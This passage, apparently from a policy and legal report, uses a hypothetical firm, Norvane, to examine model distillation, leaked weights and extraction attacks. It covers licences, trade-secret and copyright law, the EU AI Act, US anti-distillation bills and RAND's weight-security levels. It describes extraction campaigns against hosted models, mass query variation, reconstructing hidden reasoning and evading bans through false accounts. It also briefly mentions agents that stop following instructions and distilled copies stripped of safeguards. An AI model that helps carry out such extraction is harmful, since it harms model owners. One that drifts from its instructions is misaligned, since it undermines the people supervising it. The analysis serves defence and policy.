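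An average success rate can make a defence look stronger than it is, because attackers don't have to repeat the attempts that fail. In one case Anthropic describes, a company tried more than 12,000 variations, then used the few that worked on a much larger scale. At a success rate of 0.2%, 12,000 attempts would produce about 24 successes. The provider's safety then depends on how quickly it notices and blocks the methods that worked, which makes account monitoring as important as the model's resistance.

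O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for it and need it to supervise AI agents. The first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions often appears in its reasoning, so hiding it may let a mistake continue for longer.

### How the records compare with the experiments

Laboratory attacks on specialised models were far smaller than these campaigns. *MapSteal* used about 500 question-and-answer pairs, the attack on the chest X-ray model CheXagent took 1,500 queries, and the attempt to reconstruct hidden reasoning took 10,000. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 15,000 times that number, though the comparison is rough because one exchange with a programming agent can contain far more text than a medical question. However, Krishna and colleagues sent one of their BERT services 471,350 short queries, more than the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes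 to Xiaomi.

Part of the gap comes from the attackers' aims. The companies in these records wanted reasoning and programming skills that would improve a general model, while the researchers mostly wanted skill at one narrow task. A defence may therefore work better against one aim than the other. If Anthropic's measures removed 99% of the useful data from a campaign as large as Alibaba's, the equivalent of about 1.5 million exchanges would remain. That loss might frustrate a company trying to match Claude in every subject, but the remaining data would be 150 times what the researchers used to train a student model in their reasoning experiment.

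A rival copying Norvane would also be harder to detect from the volume of questions. If Norvane's customers send 10,000 questions a week, a rival sending another 10,000 in one week would double the traffic, and Norvane would surely notice. Spread over six months, the same questions would add less than 4%. However, Norvane knows its customers and roughly how many pumps each one owns, so a small firm asking about hundreds of rare faults would stand out, though it would not among millions of Claude users.

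Nobody can calculate from these cases how often specialised models leak. The NovelAI and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the files publicly, and a thief who privately sold an adapter to one competitor might leave no public trace. The distillation cases were reported by large providers with investigation teams and commercial or political reasons to publish. Most companies that fine-tune an open model have no such team, and many may keep too few logs to find a campaign afterwards. Calculating a leak rate would also require a count of all specialised models at risk, including those nobody tried to copy, and no such count exists.

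## Licences, law and official guidance

When Mistral's model leaked, its chief executive suggested that the uploader might credit the company. An owner who wants the file taken down, or wants money from whoever uses it, needs either a contract that the user broke or a legal right enforceable against people with whom it has no contract. Norvane's position depends first on the licence for its base model, a contract it didn't write.

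### What open-weight licences allow

| Licence | Redistribution | Modified versions | Training other models on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (Qwen3, gpt-oss) | Allowed, with the licence and existing notices | The modifier may set its own terms for its changes | No restriction |
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | Allowed, with the notice | No restriction | DeepSeek expressly permits "distillation for training other LLMs" |
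| Modified MIT (Kimi K2.5) | As for MIT | The largest commercial products must display the name "Kimi K2.5" | No restriction |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Allowed, with the licence and the words "Built with Llama" | The modifier owns its changes; the very largest companies need separate permission | Allowed, but the name of any released model must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemma 3 terms | Allowed, with Google's use restrictions | The same restrictions apply | A model trained on the outputs to perform like Gemma counts as a derivative |

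A licence applies to a particular release, and the next release may have different terms. Meta's April 2024 licence for Llama 3 banned using the model's outputs to improve language models outside the Llama family. Meta dropped the ban from the licence for Llama 3.1, released three months later.

None of these licences would require Norvane to publish its fine-tuned weights. It could keep its adapter secret, or sell it on stricter terms than the base model's. If it built on Gemma 3, it would have to pass Google's use restrictions on to its customers.

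Customers of hosted models have less freedom. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 forbid them from using outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Google's Gemini API terms contain a similar ban, and Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 forbid using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Providers revise these terms often, so a customer's obligations depend on the version they accepted.

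All three bans apply only if the trained model competes with the provider. A pump model trained on GPT's answers arguably doesn't compete with OpenAI, but one trained on Norvane's answers would certainly compete with Norvane. Norvane could go further and forbid customers to train any model on its answers. Some customers would object. A water company, for example, might want to train an internal tool on maintenance records that include Norvane's answers.

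### Why a contract may not cover a leaked copy

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a case about a telephone directory on CD-ROM, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit enforced the licence against the buyer but said that someone who found a copy in the street would not be bound by it. Someone who downloads Norvane's leaked adapter from a file-sharing site is in much the same position.

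Copyright usually fills this gap for software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another US appeal court, the Federal Circuit, held that a person who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe the copyright in the code. The copyright owner has a claim against anyone who copies the code without permission, including people who never accepted the licence. These claims depend on the material being protected by copyright. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that model weights and outputs mostly lack this protection under US law, so developers have few rights to license. They found that developers had suspended accounts for breaking such terms, but had not sued for damages or an injunction.

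### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law is more promising because it can apply to people who have no contract with the owner and doesn't require an author. In the United States, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act covers information that has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets a similar test.

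Reasonable measures need not be perfect. For Norvane they would probably include confidentiality agreements, encryption, access only for staff who need it, and a requirement that customers delete the files when a contract ends. Norvane would also have to follow its own procedures. In *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), the US Federal Circuit rejected trade-secret claims over information a company had disclosed under a confidentiality agreement, because the agreement required the company to confirm in writing that the information was confidential and it had not done so.

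Publishing a trade secret ends its legal protection. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the right. A leak can have the same result even when the owner did nothing wrong. In 2004, a California appeal court overturned an order against republishing DVD-decryption code, partly because the code had already spread so widely online that it was probably no longer secret. NovelAI's weights had spread similarly within days of leaking.

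Norvane must therefore consider each asset separately. If it publishes merged weights made from a public base, it also gives up its adapter's secrecy, since anyone can recover the change by subtracting the base weights. The failure reports might remain secret, because publishing a model does not publish its training data. But US law allows reverse engineering, so a downloader who extracted reports from lawfully obtained weights would have a good defence unless a contract forbade the extraction. The EU directive likewise lets people study a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to.

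### Copyright in weights, data and answers

Norvane's engineers wrote the failure reports, so copyright in both the United States and the EU protects the wording but not the facts. The US Supreme Court confirmed that distinction in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991). It is important here because Norvane's rivals want to know when a seal fails and don't need the reports' wording.

Copyright in the weights themselves is doubtful, since a training program calculates them and no person chooses the numbers. The weights may still contain someone's protected text. Two courts took different views of this in November 2025. The High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of the training pictures, because the weights did not store the pictures. A regional court in Munich held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that a model's parameters reproduced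 song lyrics it had memorised. On the Munich court's reasoning, someone who copied Norvane's weights might also be copying any reports the model had memorised word for word.

A model's answers are the hardest thing to protect. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, points to *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a US appeal court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. If nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers, training on them does not infringe copyright. But an answer that repeats an engineer's paragraph would still contain human writing. The United Kingdom's 1988 copyright act is less strict and can treat the person who arranged for a computer to generate a work as its author.

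| Asset | Trade-secret law | Copyright | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Good protection until publication | Doubtful, apart from memorised text | Binds customers who accepted it |
| Adapter | As for full weights, but publishing the merged model also reveals it | Doubtful | Binds customers who accepted it |
| Training data | Good protection, even after the model's release, if the data stays secret | Covers the engineers' wording but no facts | Binds staff and suppliers who accepted it |
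| Answers | Weak if any customer can get them | Doubtful without a human author | Binds the account holder |

The table describes the position in the United States and, broadly, in the EU.

### A customer shares the adapter

Suppose Norvane and its customers are American, and a customer posts Norvane's adapter online in breach of a confidentiality clause. Norvane can sue that customer for breach of contract and for misappropriating a trade secret, though a small pump operator may not be able to pay for the damage.

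A competitor who downloads the file has no contract with Norvane. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the competitor can still be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had disclosed the secret improperly. A file named "Norvane internal" would help prove this. The EU directive has a similar rule. A hobbyist who had no reason to suspect improper disclosure would be in a better position, at least until Norvane sent a warning. Norvane should therefore notify hosting sites and known users before the adapter spreads.

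A takedown notice is usually the quickest way to get a file off an American website, but it requires a copyright claim. Meta used one in 2023 against a GitHub project that helped people download its leaked LLaMA weights. Norvane could try the same, but the uploader might dispute whether an adapter is protected by copyright.

### A competitor trains on the answers

If the competitor opened its own account, Norvane's terms bind it, and Norvane can close the account and sue. Norvane would find it difficult to prove its loss, because it would have to show how much the answers improved the competitor's model. If the competitor bought saved answers from one of Norvane's customers, only the customer has broken a contract.

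The wider legal case against distillation is weaker than it sounds when people call it "theft". Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that US trade-secret law rarely covers a model's ordinary answers, because anyone with an account can get them. His closest contrary example is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the Eleventh Circuit let a claim proceed over the mass scraping of life-insurance quotes. Each quote was public, but together they reproduced enough of a private database to threaten its owner's business.

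Norvane could argue that case more strongly than Anthropic could. Its answers come from private failure records, and a rival who asked about every combination of symptoms might reconstruct a good part of those records. Norvane also sells to a limited number of customers and could require each one to keep the answers confidential.

Sokhansanj says his trade-secret analysis would change if distillers could obtain full, non-public reasoning, but in July 2026 he saw no evidence that they could. By the end of September, OpenAI had reported a campaign that extracted protected reasoning. If OpenAI's account is right, the trade-secret argument is now stronger for such reasoning than he judged, though not for ordinary answers.

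The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, may apply to how a competitor gains access. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the Act. Sokhansanj thinks using false accounts or borrowed credentials could be enough, especially after a provider has cut off access. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a US appeal court upheld the convictions of people who entered others' details to get past a state website's identity check. If Norvane banned a rival that then returned under a false name, it would have a much better case than if the rival had only ignored a clause about training.

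### Who is responsible after a modification

The EU's AI Act puts duties on whoever provides a general-purpose model, including documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a test for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. The indicative threshold is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original:

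C(modification) > ⅓ · C(original)

If the modifier can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the Act's threshold, which is 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it doesn't have to document the original training.

Norvane is nowhere near the limit. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and token. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, therefore took about

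6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

operations. A gigabyte of failure reports is about 250 million tokens, and going through it three times would take 3.6 × 10¹⁹, or one twenty-thousandth as many. Cursor is a different matter. If its base accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, the modification used three times as much as the original, nine times the threshold.

Other EU rules apply regardless of how much computing a company uses. If a water company used Norvane's model as a safety component in its supply network, the Act's rules for high-risk systems could apply. Data-protection law covers the engineers' names. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. Given the results of the extraction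 experiments, Norvane would find it hard to claim that its model is anonymous without testing it.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out the case for also regulating downstream developers, who modify existing models. Fine-tuning can add a dangerous skill or remove a safeguard, and either change may make rules aimed only at the original developer ineffective. The original developer can't predict every change. But downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, and many lack the information about the base model that they would need to assess its risks. Rules that a large company could comply with might stop a small one from fine-tuning at all.

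Williams and colleagues prefer to start with voluntary guidance and with duties on original developers to reduce the risks of modification. They would add targeted duties for modifiers if they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. But the original developer of an open-weight model has few ways to limit modification after release. Although a compute threshold spares thousands of harmless projects, it doesn't solve this problem because it measures the size of a change rather than its danger. Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's missing ability for less than $80, using far too little compute to make anyone a provider under the EU test.

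### American measures against distillation

The White House memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, dates from 23 April 2026. CNAS describes it as a preview of steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign organisations accountable. The memorandum did not make distillation an offence.

The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the main bill on the subject before the U.S. Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), by 43 votes to 0, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the policy group IAPS. As introduced, the bill would require the government to identify foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks", publish their names and consider them for the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The president could also freeze their American assets. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated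 that H.R. 8283 would require $35 million in spending through 2031. The bill was still not law on 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it.

Three other bills had also been introduced or announced by late October:

- The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let AI companies share information about distillation and other threats with less fear of competition law. Senator Jim Banks' office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), dates its introduction to 23 July. The summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) describes the protection as an affirmative defence, which a company would have to raise and prove if someone sued it.
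- The *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (S. 5252) went to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August. Senator Bill Hagerty's office, announcing the bill that day, listed public exposure, export controls and financial sanctions among its measures, much like those in the House bill.
- The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported it on 22 October, ahead of its release.

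Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the US government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Congress has moved faster on hardware. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported in early December that three bills, all on chips or chipmaking machines, were about to be added to the annual defence bill.

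### How broad a ban would be

Supporters of the bills argue that distillation lets foreign rivals skip most of the cost of research. Representative Pat Harrigan, who is sponsoring the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that these rivals could stay 6 to 12 months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the spending. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) adds that a copy may keep the original's abilities without its safeguards, as happened with the medical model that Jahan and Sun distilled.

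Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but considers its definition of an attack too broad. As introduced, the bill covers extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, if the person also gets round access controls, uses fraudulent credentials, or breaks terms that specifically prohibit training on outputs. Breaking the terms is enough without either of the other two conditions, so the terms each company writes would help determine what the government could punish.

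The list of possible targets is also broad. Besides organisations from China and Russia, an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack on an American-owned model. A French university that trained a small medical model on an American model's answers, against the provider's terms, could meet this definition. The government would probably not want to sanction it, but a cautious university might drop the project anyway. Because the bill applies only to foreigners, it would not help Norvane against a competitor in Ohio.

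Maldonado would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and add explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each organisation it names. Without one, a company could be listed because of a competitor's private logs. Such a summary would matter in a case like Moonshot's, where the evidence behind the accusations is uneven.

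Sokhansanj doubts that distillation needs new property rights. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that AI companies generally distil one another's models, and the White House science adviser has called legitimate distillation vital to open models. The leading developers also learned from published research, open-source software and other people's writing, and several American ones face lawsuits for doing so. Sokhansanj argues that if these developers could stop others from learning from their models' answers, a few companies would gain even more control over the technology.

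He would rather start by finding out how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities, and help companies detect fraudulent accounts. Rules against using false identities and evading bans would cover most of the conduct described in Anthropic's reports without making ordinary distillation unlawful. They wouldn't cover a rival that buys answers from a genuine customer, so Norvane would still need a contract to cover that.

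### Guidance on protecting the weights

RAND's study of model weight security defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a system should be able to resist. Companies can use these levels to decide how much security they need.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough resources of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
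| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommends keeping few copies of the weights, storing them on a small number of closely controlled systems, and limiting who can access them. It also advises companies to plan for malicious insiders and to restrict the interfaces through which weights could leave. It judged that no one could yet reach level 5. American and allied security agencies gave similar advice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024), which recommends isolating the storage that holds the weights and protecting it with dedicated hardware where possible. PYMNTS describes a Senate bill that would require the National Security Agency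 to write a guide on protecting weights and limiting insider threats.

Norvane's most likely thieves are its own engineers and its competitors, so level 3 would suit it well. It has little reason to expect an attack by a thousand state hackers. These measures address break-ins like the one at NovelAI. They would have helped Mistral less, because the person who leaked its model had legitimate access. Securing the file also doesn't prevent distillation.
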